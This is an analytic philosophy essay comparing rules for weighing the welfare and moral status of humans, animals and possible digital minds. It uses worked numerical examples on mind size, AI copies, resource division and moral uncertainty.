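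Bradford Saad cites larger figures in *Why digital minds could be a big deal*. In his survey with Caviola, experts predicted that the total welfare capacity of digital minds would overtake humanity's five to ten years after the first one appeared. The question assumed that the first would be a machine learning system with subjective experience and would arrive by 2040. For the distant future, Saad quotes Toby Newberry's estimates that the solar system could hold 10³⁰ digital people and the reachable universe 10⁵⁴. These assume that digital people are as energy-efficient as human brains and use 1% of the energy from stars. Newberry's figure for biological people in the reachable universe is a billion times smaller.

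Nobody knows whether any of these systems would have moral standing, or how many would. Saad thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI systems with standing are possible at all. In *Digital Minds*, Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that some theories of consciousness rule out conscious software and others allow it, and the three disagree about which theories are plausible. They also report that in 2023 David Chalmers suggested a 5–10% probability that the language models of the time were conscious. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite several philosophers who think an AI system could have standing without being conscious. The calculations below assume that the systems do have standing and show what the combining rules would then imply.

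### The best size for a mind

Someone with a fixed amount of computing power could run many small minds or a few large ones. Shulman and Bostrom consider a scale of minds, from insect-sized ones up to superintelligences that do more computation than all human brains together. Larger minds need more computing power and presumably matter more. Many tiny minds will have the most total welfare if a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the computing power it needs, and a few giant minds will if it grows faster.

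To see what status adds, let *c* be a mind's sophistication, with *c* = 1 for a human-size mind. Suppose a mind costs *c* to run, has welfare of √*c*, and has a status that depends on the rule. A budget that could run one million human-size minds could instead run 100 million minds with *c* = 0.01, each with a welfare of 0.1, or 10,000 minds with *c* = 100, each with a welfare of 10.

| Rule | *c* = 0.01 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 100 |
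|---|---|---|---|
| Equal status | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Status equal to *c* | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Status equal to *c*, capped at 1 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| √*w*, no status | 31,600,000 | 1,000,000 | 31,600 |
| *s* × √*w*, with *s* = *c* | 316,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,160,000 |
| *s* × √(*w*/*s*), with *s* = *c* | 3,160,000 | 1,000,000 | 316,000 |
| Lexical priority from *c* = 1: top tier, then lower tier | 0, then 10,000,000 | 1,000,000, then 0 | 100,000, then 0 |

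The numbers can be compared within a row but not between rows. The choice determines who exists, so all the totals rest on the assumption that it is good to create beings with good lives. Someone who rejects this assumption can imagine that all the minds already exist and that the budget determines which ones keep running.

If all the minds have equal status, the tiny minds have the larger total. If status rises in proportion to sophistication, the giant minds have the larger total by the same factor. More generally, if welfare grows as *c*^*a* and status as *c*^*b*, the total is proportional to *c*^(*a* + *b* − 1). Large minds are therefore best if *a* + *b* is more than 1, and small minds if it is less. If status rose with the square root of sophistication, *a* and *b* would both be 0.5 and every size would be equally good. A slight error in estimating either exponent would then make either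 the smallest possible minds or the largest appear best.

A unitarian therefore doesn't have to favour tiny minds. If welfare grew as *c*^1.5, the giant minds in the table would have ten times the total welfare of the human-size ones, even if all the minds had equal status. The square root is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how welfare grows with the size of a digital mind.

The rules also give higher totals at sizes more extreme than those in the table. With equal status, minds with *c* = 0.000001 would have a total of a billion, so a unitarian who accepted the square root would want the smallest minds that have any welfare. These minds might be very small, since Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness seem to allow extremely simple conscious systems. With status equal to *c*, spending the whole budget on one enormous mind would also give a total of a billion.

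If status is ignored, giving priority to the worse off strengthens the case for the tiny minds, since each has less welfare. If status counts, the result depends on where it enters the formula. When we apply the priority function to welfare and then multiply by status, the giant minds still win, though by less. When we also divide welfare by status before applying the function, the tiny minds win. Two prioritarians could therefore agree on every mind's status and welfare, and on how much priority to give the worse off, but make opposite choices about which minds to build.

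Human-size minds do best on only two of these rules. If status stops rising at the human level, smaller minds have less status than human-size ones, and larger minds have no more. Under lexical priority, the tiny minds fall below the threshold, and human-size minds need the fewest resources of those that reach it. Both results depend on setting the cap or threshold exactly at *c* = 1. If it were at *c* = 3, minds three times as sophisticated as ours would be best.

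Shulman and Bostrom think it would be suspicious if human-size minds turned out to be optimal. They add that even if our size were optimal, our brains' structure probably wouldn't be. For example, much of the human brain processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as others and have the same moral status.

A smooth curve can also put the best size near ours without a cap. If status is log₁₀(1 + 9*c*), the modified logarithm from the previous section, the total is highest at about *c* = 0.44. But the 9 is arbitrary. Replacing it with 99, and rescaling so that humans still have a status of 1, moves the best size to about *c* = 0.04. A theorist would need a reason for choosing between these constants other than liking the result.

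### Happy ants and happy mice

Sebo (2023) argues in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* that utilitarians should accept that tiny minds could take priority. The title is a pun on Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which one can reach by small steps. Two million people with 999,999 units of pleasure each seem better than one million people with a million units each, and four million people with 999,998 units each seem better still. If we keep doubling the population and removing one unit per person, we eventually reach a vast population whose members have one unit each.

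Sebo applies the same reasoning across species. If we have to choose between creating a population of humans and a population of ants, and the ants would have more pleasure in total, we should create the ants, other things being equal. Large numbers of microbes or AI systems could take priority over the ants, even if each was very unlikely to be sentient.

Sebo assumes that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, that the total is what counts, and that we should always do what is best. A critic could reject any of these assumptions. Someone who rejects hedonism, for example, might deny that human and ant well-being are comparable. Sebo thinks accepting the conclusion is better than giving up these features of utilitarianism. He expects people to find the conclusion implausible even if it is true, because they favour their own species and are bad at imagining large numbers.

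A constant status multiplier is another way to resist this conclusion, but a large enough population can still outweigh it. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* puts the number of insects at about 10¹⁹ and considers the possibility that each has at least a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain. Together, they would have at least as much capacity as 10 trillion humans, or about 1,250 times as much as the eight billion people alive. Giving insects a status multiplier below 1/1,250 would put humanity back ahead of a total of that size, but a population of digital insects with 1,250 times that total could outweigh humanity again.

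Schwitzgebel uses a similar case against utilitarianism in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025). Yayflies, from a novel by Ned Beauman, are insects engineered to spend their few hours of adult life in bliss. Suppose a yayfly has a 0.1% chance of being sentient and, if it is, gets a millionth of the pleasure of a human lifetime. Suppose also that 100 million yayflies a day cost as much as sustaining one person, and that a person lives for 100,000 days. The expected pleasure of the yayflies is then:

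0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000 human lifetimes

Schwitzgebel gives the total as 1,000, which seems to be an arithmetic error. He suggests that anyone who finds it wrong to prioritise the yayflies should consider whether classical utilitarianism is mistaken. Non-utilitarians face this problem too, because, as Sebo points out, any theory with a duty to help others needs some way to choose between a few large animals and many small ones.

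Another argument starts from how efficiently different species turn resources into welfare. A person eats roughly 600 times as much as a mouse. Even if the person gets 100 times as much pleasure from a meal, the same food produces six times as much pleasure in mice. If the rest of life is similar, someone who wants to maximise welfare has a reason to replace people with happy mice. A hierarchy theorist can avoid this conclusion by giving mice a status below one sixth of a person's, but a more efficient animal would need a still lower status.

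People who accept the original Repugnant Conclusion often say that it has no practical importance, because the planet couldn't support that many humans, and forcing people to have enough children would be wrong and would make them miserable. These replies don't work for mice, which are small and which people already breed in large numbers, and they work even less well for software. Since a mouse's brain is much simpler than a person's, digital mice would probably need less computing power than digital people, so moving to computers doesn't by itself make human-like minds the best use of resources.

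One reply is that the best human activities, such as philosophy and music, contribute far more to welfare than eating does. If they contribute enough, people become the most efficient species. But the same argument then favours filling the world with people and clearing away wild animals, who would use resources less efficiently. Many people dislike both worlds because they value wilderness and a variety of species, and no rule that only adds up individuals' welfare, with or without adjusting for status, gives these any value of their own. An AI system might also do more philosophy per unit of energy than a person, so people might only temporarily be the most efficient at producing higher goods.

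Sebo gives practical reasons not to start replacing people with insects. Most insects die young, so it would be hard to ensure that they had good lives. Human survival also matters because only humans, or their successors, could eventually spread happy beings beyond Earth. In the long run, he expects the best population to be either many much smaller beings or a few much larger ones. In the model above, it is many smaller beings if *a* + *b* is below 1 and a few larger ones if it is above 1.

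These practical reasons count more strongly against replacing people with insects than against replacing them with AI systems. Designers could avoid high infant mortality in AI systems, and advanced systems might no longer need human caretakers. The best practical objection to building billions of tiny digital minds is that nobody can currently tell whether they would be happy, or would feel anything, but more research could remove this objection. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* asks whether Sebo's principles would then favour a planet covered in server farms, with humans working as janitors. One of its two authors is tempted to conclude that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, and the other is more inclined to reject any principle that implies this.

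### One system or many

To use any of these rules, we need to know how many minds there are. Suppose we could describe a computing cluster as one mind with *c* = 100, 100 minds with *c* = 1, or 10,000 minds with *c* = 0.01. Suppose also that the cluster contains 100 units of welfare on every description, divided equally among its minds.

| Description | Plain sum | Status equal to *c* | √*w*, no status |
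|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mind with welfare of 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 100 minds with welfare of 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 minds with welfare of 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |

The plain sum of welfare is the same whether a cluster is counted as one mind or many. When status rises with sophistication, treating the parts as a single mind multiplies the value of the same welfare by up to 10,000. A priority function gives the welfare more value when it is split among many minds, because each is then worse off. Hierarchy theorists and prioritarians therefore need a theory of where one mind ends and another begins, even if they already know how much welfare a cluster contains. Unitarians who add up welfare can avoid the question only if they can measure the total without first counting minds.

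Recent work on AI identity distinguishes the underlying model, the persona it adopts, and the separate instances that talk to different users, and any of these could be counted. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* instead counts by social or economic relationship, so one model that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people on the same hardware counts as a hundred minds. This makes sense for measuring effects on society, but if the hundred friends were one subject, using the count as *n* in a combining rule would exaggerate that subject's importance a hundredfold.

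In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) propose a way to individuate AI systems that doesn't depend on whether they are conscious. An AI system has a "functional self" if it distinguishes itself from others, remembers its own past, has beliefs about itself, and has goals of its own. These features must work together to guide what it does. Two systems have the same self to the extent that their memories, beliefs and goals are similar and play similar roles. A new agent with the same personality but none of the memories is only a similar character.

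For Yoshizawa and Kanai, an exact copy has the same self as the original, but each copy is a separate candidate for having welfare. They also argue that copies with the same goals have the same interests. If welfare depends on achieving one's goals, a thousand identical copies don't have a thousand times as much at stake, and deleting one needn't frustrate any goal that another can still achieve. As the copies accumulate different experiences, their selves diverge, and deleting one becomes a greater potential harm. If welfare instead depends on experience, each copy may count separately from the start.

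Suppose we can give either one unit of welfare to each of a thousand new copies of an AI system or 50 units to one person. Each copy has a status of 0.1, and the person has a status of 1, so the person's gain is worth 50. If each copy counts separately, the copies' gains are worth 1,000 × 0.1 = 100, and we should help them. If their identical interests count only once, the gains are worth 0.1, and we should help the person. Both calculations use the same status and the same gain per copy, so knowing the right multiplier isn't enough to decide whom to help.

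The view that identical interests count once is plausible for some goals but much less so for pain. If a thousand copies all want a theorem proved, one proof satisfies them all, and it is odd to say that making more copies made the proof more valuable. If a thousand copies are each in agony, relieving one leaves 999 in agony. Yoshizawa and Kanai allow for this difference but don't offer a formula for copies that have partly diverged.

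Counting every copy also lets the owners of AI systems increase their moral claims by making more copies. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar problem with voting. If people could duplicate themselves, elections might depend on who could afford the most duplicates, so a society might require people to share their vote with their copies. That rule could be fair because votes are a means of sharing power, but it wouldn't show that a copy's suffering matters less because someone made the copy to gain influence.

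### Leaving humans one part in ten thousand

If super-beneficiaries already existed and everyone followed simple utilitarianism, humans would have to give them everything and die out once they were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- (A) Humans get all resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get all resources.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, C is about 99.99% as good as B. Shulman and Bostrom suggest C may also be at least 90% as good as A from an ordinary human perspective, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger that 0.01% of it would still be a vast amount of wealth.

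An objection in the forum post on their paper is that they don't explain the figure of 90%. Diminishing returns alone aren't enough to explain it. If human welfare rose with the logarithm of resources, people left with a ten-thousandth of their resources would keep 90% of their welfare only if they had started with 10⁴⁰ times what a person needed for a life of zero welfare. The figure is more plausible if there is a limit to how much resources can improve a human life. Suppose a person with resources *r* gets *r*/(*r* + *k*) of the maximum welfare, so that *k* is enough to get halfway there. Then C gives people 90% of the welfare that A does if total resources are about 90,000*k* per person.

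Even on these assumptions, the compromise isn't the best outcome for either side. A utilitarian with a free choice would choose B, since 0.01% of the reachable universe could support 10⁵⁰ of Newberry's digital people. But C may still appeal to both sides because neither can be sure of getting its way. Suppose that either A or B will happen without an agreement, and that A is worth nothing to the utilitarian and B is worth nothing to humans. The utilitarian should then accept C unless B is more than 99.99% likely, and humans should accept it unless A is more than 90% likely. Both gain from the agreement if the probability of B is between 10% and 99.99%.

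Without this bargaining, whether C is a good division depends on the combining rule.

A constant multiplier can justify giving humans a small share of resources, because the first resources people receive do them much more good than later ones. Lowering the digital minds' multiplier raises that share less than proportionally. If 0.01% were the best share for humans under the formula *r*/(*r* + *k*), dividing the digital minds' multiplier by 100 would raise it only to about 0.11%. People would already be close to the best lives that resources can provide, so most of the remaining resources would still do more good for the digital minds.

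For prioritarians, how much priority humans should get over digital minds depends on how much welfare each digital mind has. If digital minds are sophisticated and extremely happy, humans are worse off and should get more than they would if we simply maximized total welfare. If digital minds are simple and have very little welfare each, priority to the worse off supports giving them more and humans less.

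Partial aggregation supports a guaranteed minimum for humans if the alternative is to let people die so that each of a trillion comfortable minds can be slightly happier. It gives humans less protection if the minds need the same resources as the humans to survive, because the minds' claims would then be strong enough to be added together and weighed against the humans' claims.

C is unacceptable as a final division under a lexical rule. If humans are in the top tier and digital minds are below it, no amount of digital welfare can justify giving up a tenth of human welfare. If the digital minds are super-patients in a tier above humans, even 0.01% is too much to leave for humans, provided it could do the digital minds any good. Someone who accepted a lexical rule could agree to C only as protection against getting nothing.

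An agreement might also be hard to keep once digital minds outnumbered humans and thought much faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who have good lives and want to uphold the agreement. They acknowledge that engineering these minds' preferences to secure their consent may be objectionable, much as people might object to parents genetically engineering their children to be obedient.

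## Deciding when the multiplier or the rule is unknown

Someone who has to choose between people and farmed fish, or between people and AI systems, doesn't know which multiplier is correct, or even whether a multiplier is the right kind of rule. The usual way to handle an unknown quantity is to average over its possible values, weighting each by its probability. If *p* is the probability that a being has moral standing, the expected status-adjusted welfare from helping it is:

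*p* × (the average of *s* × gain, supposing it has standing)

In the running example, each simple being gains 1 and has a status of 0.01. If there is a 50% chance that such beings have standing, each contributes 0.005, and the break-even number doubles from 5,000 to 10,000.

The formula uses the average of the product of status and gain, which can differ from the product of their averages. Suppose a simple being is equally likely to have a status of 0.01 and gain 1, or to have a status of 0.1 and gain 5. Multiplying the average status by the average gain gives 0.055 × 3 = 0.165, but the average of the two products is 0.255. The second figure is higher because status and gain rise together, as they would if the same mental abilities increased both.

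An expected multiplier doesn't distinguish between a small chance of high status and the certainty of low status. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) discusses Emma, a whole brain emulation (software that reproduces the workings of a human brain). It argues that her treatment needs a justification even if there is only a 1% chance that she has moral interests. If having them would give her a human's status, her expected multiplier is 0.01, the same as that of a being whose multiplier is certain to be 0.01.

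### Why unlikely multipliers dominate the average

Suppose someone thinks a being's status is 0.001 with 90% probability, 0.01 with 9% probability and 1 with 1% probability. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.01 = 0.0118. About 85% of it comes from the 1% chance that the status is 1. If that chance were 2% instead, the average would nearly double, although hardly anyone could tell whether 1% or 2% was the better estimate.

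The probability that an animal has moral standing usually matters less than its moral weight, because a probability can't exceed 1. In *Preliminary thoughts on moral weight* (2018), Luke Muehlhauser puts this probability between 0.2 and 1, a factor of five, for any animal at least as complex as a crab. For moral weight, where a human is 1, he suggests ranges that someone with certain intuitions might give, such as 0.00005 to 10 for chickens, a factor of 200,000, and 0.00001 to 13 for rainbow trout.

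Muehlhauser assumes that only conscious experience matters, so his weights mostly concern welfare rather than status as this report defines it. Some exceed 1 because small animals may have more moments of experience per minute, or may feel things more intensely without language to distract them. But a wide range affects an average in the same way whether it measures welfare or status. If we assume that the true weight for chickens lies within his range and that every order of magnitude in it is equally likely, the median is 0.022 but the average is 0.82.

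People's own trade-offs between animals and humans vary just as widely. Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* describes a survey of 490 people on the value of various animals compared with humans. Many gave every animal the same value as a human, many thought a human was infinitely more valuable or that the two were incommensurable, and some gave animals quadrillions of times less value. The people who answered "equal" largely determine the average if we measure the value of a chicken in humans, but a single answer of "infinite" makes the average infinite if we measure the value of a human in chickens.

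### Two envelopes

Muehlhauser warns readers to remember "two-envelope effects" before multiplying his weights by anything. These are named after a puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another. You pick one, which contains some amount *x*. The other is equally likely to contain 2*x* or *x*/2, so it seems to be worth 1.25*x* on average, and you should switch. But by the same reasoning, you should then switch back.

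Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project*, explains the mistake using envelopes that contain $10 and $20. Switching gains you $10 if you hold the $10 and loses you $10 if you hold the $20, so the two cancel out. Switching looks profitable only because *x* stands for $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

Status multipliers create a similar problem. Suppose the sophisticated being in the running example is a human, and a unit of a simple being's welfare is equally likely to count 0.01 times or 1 times as much as a unit of human welfare.

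| | Fixing the human at 1 | Fixing the simple being at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| If the simple being has low status | Simple being = 0.01 | Human = 100 |
| If they have equal status | Simple being = 1 | Human = 1 |
| Average | Simple being = 0.505 | Human = 50.5 |
| Simple being's worth in humans | 0.505 | 1/50.5, or about 0.02 |
| Break-even number | 99 | 2,525 |

With 1,000 simple beings, the agent should help them according to the first column but help the human according to the second, even though both columns use the same two exchange rates and the same odds.

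They differ in how much they assume is at stake if the simple being has low status. If the simple being's value is held fixed, a human's welfare counts 100 times as much when the simple being has low status as when the two have equal status, so the low-status possibility has far more influence on the average. A compromise in which the human's welfare counted 10 times as much would make the simple being worth 0.1 of a human and give a break-even number of 500. Other choices could give any number between 50 and 5,000.

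Brian Tomasik described the problem in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He thinks we can solve it when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose we care about the rate at which neurons fire in certain pleasure centres. We measure a human's rate and call it 1, and we think two elephants are equally likely to have a combined rate of 0.5 or 2. The elephants' expected combined rate is 1.25, so we should favour them over the human. No paradox arises, because firing rates provide a fixed unit.

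Tomasik argues that when the uncertainty is moral, the different views share no common unit. A moral view on which a human is worth 1 and two elephants 0.5 recommends the same choices as one on which the human is worth 1,000 and the elephants 500. But if we average the view with a rival, whichever uses the larger numbers will dominate the result. He therefore advises against averaging multipliers that reflect different moral views.

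The choice of unit can affect how donors divide very large sums. In a 2018 passage quoted in *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* (St. Jules, 2024), Holden Karnofsky considers a doner who is unsure whether improving a chicken's life is worth more than 1% as much as improving a human's, or nothing. If the donor measures value in human lives, a probability above 10% for the first view makes chickens worth more than 0.1% as much as humans in expectation, and the donor would probably give a lot of money to help chickens. If the unit is instead a chicken's life, a human is worth either less than 100 chickens or, on the human-centred view, an astronomical number, and a 10% probability for the human-centred view is enough to settle the decision in favour of humans. Karnofsky finds the first method more intuitive but sees no clear principle for choosing it.

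### What would justify a unit

A unit whose size we don't know can still be safe to use. In the envelope puzzle, if we measure each envelope's contents as a share of the total, each contains half the total on average, so there is no reason to switch. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, proves that, roughly, a unit is safe if its expected size is the same in each of the possibilities we are averaging over. The total has the same expected size whichever envelope contains more, but the amount in your envelope doesn't.

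Fixing the human multiplier at 1 therefore requires a reason to think that human welfare matters equally whether simple beings have low status or equal status.

St. Jules and Shiller offer such a reason for uncertainty about welfare. People know from their own experience how bad a pricked finger feels, and learning how many neurons were involved wouldn't make it feel better or worse. A discovery about the ratio between human and chicken suffering should therefore change our estimate of the chicken's suffering, not of our own. St. Jules compares this to finding out that ice is water, which would show that the world contains more water than we thought without changing the water we already knew about. He adds that we can't set the value of the chicken's suffering at 1 if it might not matter at all, because we would then have to divide by zero.

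Several people objected to this in the comments on Shiller's post. Suppose a human and an alien are each unsure which of them has the greater capacity for welfare. If each fixes their own welfare at 1, each concludes that the other's is greater on average. One commenter, titotal, thinks they should treat each other as equals because their situations are symmetrical. Shiller grants that the result is weird but thinks they can reasonably disagree, since each has felt only their own experiences.

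Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, imagines someone who has forgotten what any experience is like and starts out indifferent between helping a human and helping an alien. This person would switch to the human for a penny. After regaining human experiences, they would fix the human unit and pay twopence to switch back, so they would predictably lose a penny. St. Jules replies that people are never in this position, because they start from their own experiences. He accepts that an AI might be, and thinks it could then use a method that doesn't need a common unit.

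Even within a single human life, there may be no obvious unit for comparing harms. St. Jules points out that someone might think, with equal probability, that a certain pain matters twice or half as much as a certain frustrated preference. If the pain is the unit, the frustrated preference matters 1.25 times as much as the pain on average, but if the frustrated preference is the unit, the pain matters 1.25 times as much on average.

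Despite these difficulties, holding the value of human welfare fixed seems reasonable when we are unsure how much a mouse feels. It is much harder to justify when we are unsure about the mouse's moral status. A unitarian and a hierarchy theorist can agree exactly on how bad a person's toothache feels but disagree about why it matters, so knowing how the toothache feels doesn't establish that it has the same moral value on both views.

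Shiller suggests that we can compare moral theories that aren't too different by assuming they give something the same value if they value it for exactly the same reasons. For instance, one kind of hedonist might value all pleasures alike, while another sees additional reasons to value complex ones. We could match the two theories on simple pleasures. Human welfare would then be worth more on the second theory.

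Applied to status, this method gives different results depending on how a hierarchy theorist explains the gap. Suppose a person's pain matters for the same reason as a mouse's, plus a further reason that comes from being a person. Then both views give the mouse's pain the same value. We should hold that value fixed, so a being whose multiplier is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 is worth about 0.02 of a human. If the theorist instead thinks that every pain would matter as much as a person's if nothing discounted it, and that something discounts the mouse's, we should hold the value of the person's pain fixed, and the being is worth 0.505 of a human. Both theorists could accept a multiplier of 0.01 and agree about every choice, so we can't tell from their exchange rate which unit to use.

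### Lexical rules and small risks

Lexical rules face a problem even when the agent is certain that the rule is correct, because outcomes are uncertain. The natural extension is to calculate each tier's expected total and compare the top tier first. Suppose an agent can either relieve the agony of ten million simple beings for certain or create a one-in-a-billion chance that a top-tier being gains one unit of welfare. The second option has the higher expected total in the top tier, so under this rule the agent should choose it.

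Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost any action has some chance of almost any result. Nearly every action slightly changes the prospects of someone in the top tier, so lower tiers would practically never affect a decision. Assigning top-tier benefits an infinite value would be worse, because it creates a problem that comparing tiers separately avoids. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a doctor choosing between three medicines whose chances of killing the patient are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If death is infinitely bad, all three have the same infinitely bad expected value, and the doctor has no reason to prefer the safest.

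The agent may also be unsure which tier a being belongs to. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simple beings have whatever ability puts a being in the top tier. The expected top-tier gain from helping *n* of them is 0.01 × *n*, compared with 50 from helping the sophisticated being, so the break-even number is 5,000, the same as under a status multiplier of 0.01. If the agent averages this way, the lexical rule gives the sophisticated being priority over any number of simple beings only if the agent is certain that they don't belong in its tier. Few people could be that certain about AI systems whose abilities are hard to assess.

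Defenders of lexical rules could avoid these results by giving the top tier absolute priority only when a benefit to it is certain. But benefits are almost never certain, so the priority would almost never apply.

They could also ignore chances below a cut-off. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a problem for this approach. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will bury ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not be doing it on purpose. An absolute ban on killing the innocent seems to require some level of confidence in the skier's guilt above which shooting is allowed.

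A cut-off causes problems when risks are combined. Suppose the cut-off is 1%, and each of two farming reforms would spare a million animals agony but has an independent 0.6% chance of killing a person. Each risk is below the cut-off, so each reform is permissible on its own. If the government adopts both, the chance that someone dies is about 1.2%, so adopting both is forbidden. This violates a principle that Huemer calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong: if each of two actions is right whether or not one does the other, it is right to do both.

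A defender could apply the cut-off only to the combined risk of everything an agent does. But a government that took 11,000 independent one-in-a-million risks would exceed a 1% cut-off, so in practice avoiding tiny risks to people would again take priority over any benefit to animals.

The verdict can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of ten million pills that cure headaches, except for a few that are poisonous. Suppose ten are poisonous and the cut-off is one in five million. If we treat "a poisonous pill" as one outcome, its probability is one in a million and we can't ignore it. If we treat each poisonous pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million and we can ignore them all. If we also list each harmless pill separately, every outcome falls below the cut-off and we have none left to evaluate.

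Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes, meaning those that would need special explanation, instead of improbable ones. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver would need an explanation, such as failed brakes, so the driver may ignore that risk. Picking a poisonous pill from a pile that contains some needs no special explanation, however finely we divide the outcomes. This removes the inconsistency, but picking the only poisonous pill from a pile of ten billion would also need no special explanation, so the lexical rule would still give that tiny risk to a person priority over the agony of any number of animals.

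Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that absolutists can deal with risk using ordinary expected utility theory. Smith explains that, in their method, each additional headache adds less disvalue than the one before, so that the total never reaches the disvalue of a death. The ceiling discussed earlier works the same way. With a ceiling of 40, no number of simple beings can outweigh a guaranteed gain of 50 to the sophisticated being. A 50% chance of that gain is worth 25, which about 3,900 simple beings can balance. A 1% chance is worth 0.5, which about 50 can balance.

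This method handles risk much more smoothly than a cut-off does, and a tiny chance of a benefit no longer overrides everything else. However, it works only for gains above a certain size. The full lexical rule gives priority to even the smallest top-tier gain, but whatever ceiling above zero is set, some of those gains will be too small to exceed it. The method also makes the value of helping one individual depend on how many others are helped, which Smith considers a significant drawback even when everyone involved is human.

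### Uncertainty between rules

An agent might also be unsure whether to use a lexical rule or a multiplier. Suppose the two seem equally likely to be correct, and the multiplier for simple beings would be 0.01. The agent needs a common scale to average them.

Here the choice of unit determines whether any number of simple beings can outweigh sophisticated ones. If we fix the sophisticated being's welfare at 1 per unit, the simple being's welfare is worth 0.01 under the multiplier. Under the lexical rule, it adds nothing to the top-tier total, so we might count it as 0. The average is 0.005, and the break-even number is 10,000. If we instead fix the simple being's welfare at 1, the sophisticated being's is worth 100 under the multiplier and more than any finite number under the lexical rule. There is then no break-even number, even if the agent thinks the lexical rule has only a one-in-a-million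 chance of being correct.

Neither scale represents the lexical rule well. Setting the simple being at 0 treats its welfare as worthless, but the rule lets that welfare break ties. Setting the sophisticated being at infinity brings back the problem with the three medicines. As Riedener (2020) observes in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, maximising expected moral value assumes that we can compare value across theories, so anyone who recommends it must explain what such comparisons mean.

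In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend averaging where comparisons are possible. For theories that measure value in amounts but share no unit, they propose rescaling each theory so that its values have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. This prevents a theory from gaining influence just because someone wrote it with larger numbers. But a lexical rule gives each outcome a list of totals, one for each tier, and these lists don't have a variance in the ordinary sense. If we ignored this and rescaled over just two options, the gap in value between them would be the same size under each rule. Averaging would then always favour the option ranked higher by the more probable rule, whether the choice affected a hundred simple beings or a trillion.

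Tomasik prefers to imagine a moral parliament, in which delegates for each moral view bargain with one another. An unlikely view gets few delegates, so it can't determine every decision just because the stakes would be infinite if it were true. The delegates might split a donor's budget, giving half to people and half to animals if the two views are equally likely. A rescuer who can save either a person or a boatload of mice can't split the choice this way.

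Bargaining does better when there are several decisions. Suppose an agent faces these two:

- *Comfort or agony:* give the sophisticated being 0.001 units of comfort, or spare each of 100,000 simple beings a loss of 50.
- *Large gain or many small ones:* give the sophisticated being 50 units, or give one unit to each of 20,000 simple beings.

In both decisions, the lexical delegates want to help the sophisticated being and the multiplier delegates want to help the simple beings. If the parliament tossed a coin for each decision, the lexical delegates could expect a top-tier gain of about 25, and the multiplier delegates could expect about 25,125 units of status-adjusted welfare. If they instead agree to spare the simple beings their agony in the first decision and help the sophisticated being in the second, the lexical delegates get 50 and the multiplier delegates get 50,050, so both do better.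 Each side uses its own rule to compare the deal with the coin tosses, so nobody has to convert one rule's units into the other's. Similarly, humans and utilitarians could both accept a 99.99% division of resources for different reasons.

But the agreement depends on what would happen without it. If the lexical rule were 60% likely and the majority decided every vote, the lexical rule's delegates could win both decisions and secure a top-tier gain of 50.001. They would get only 50 from the deal, so they would refuse it, and the 100,000 simple beings would suffer for 0.001 units of comfort. If a weighted coin toss settled each decision instead, those delegates could expect only about 30 without a deal, so they would have a reason to compromise. Someone who uses a moral parliament therefore has to choose a fallback as well as probabilities for the rules, and the rival rules don't determine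 which fallback is fair.
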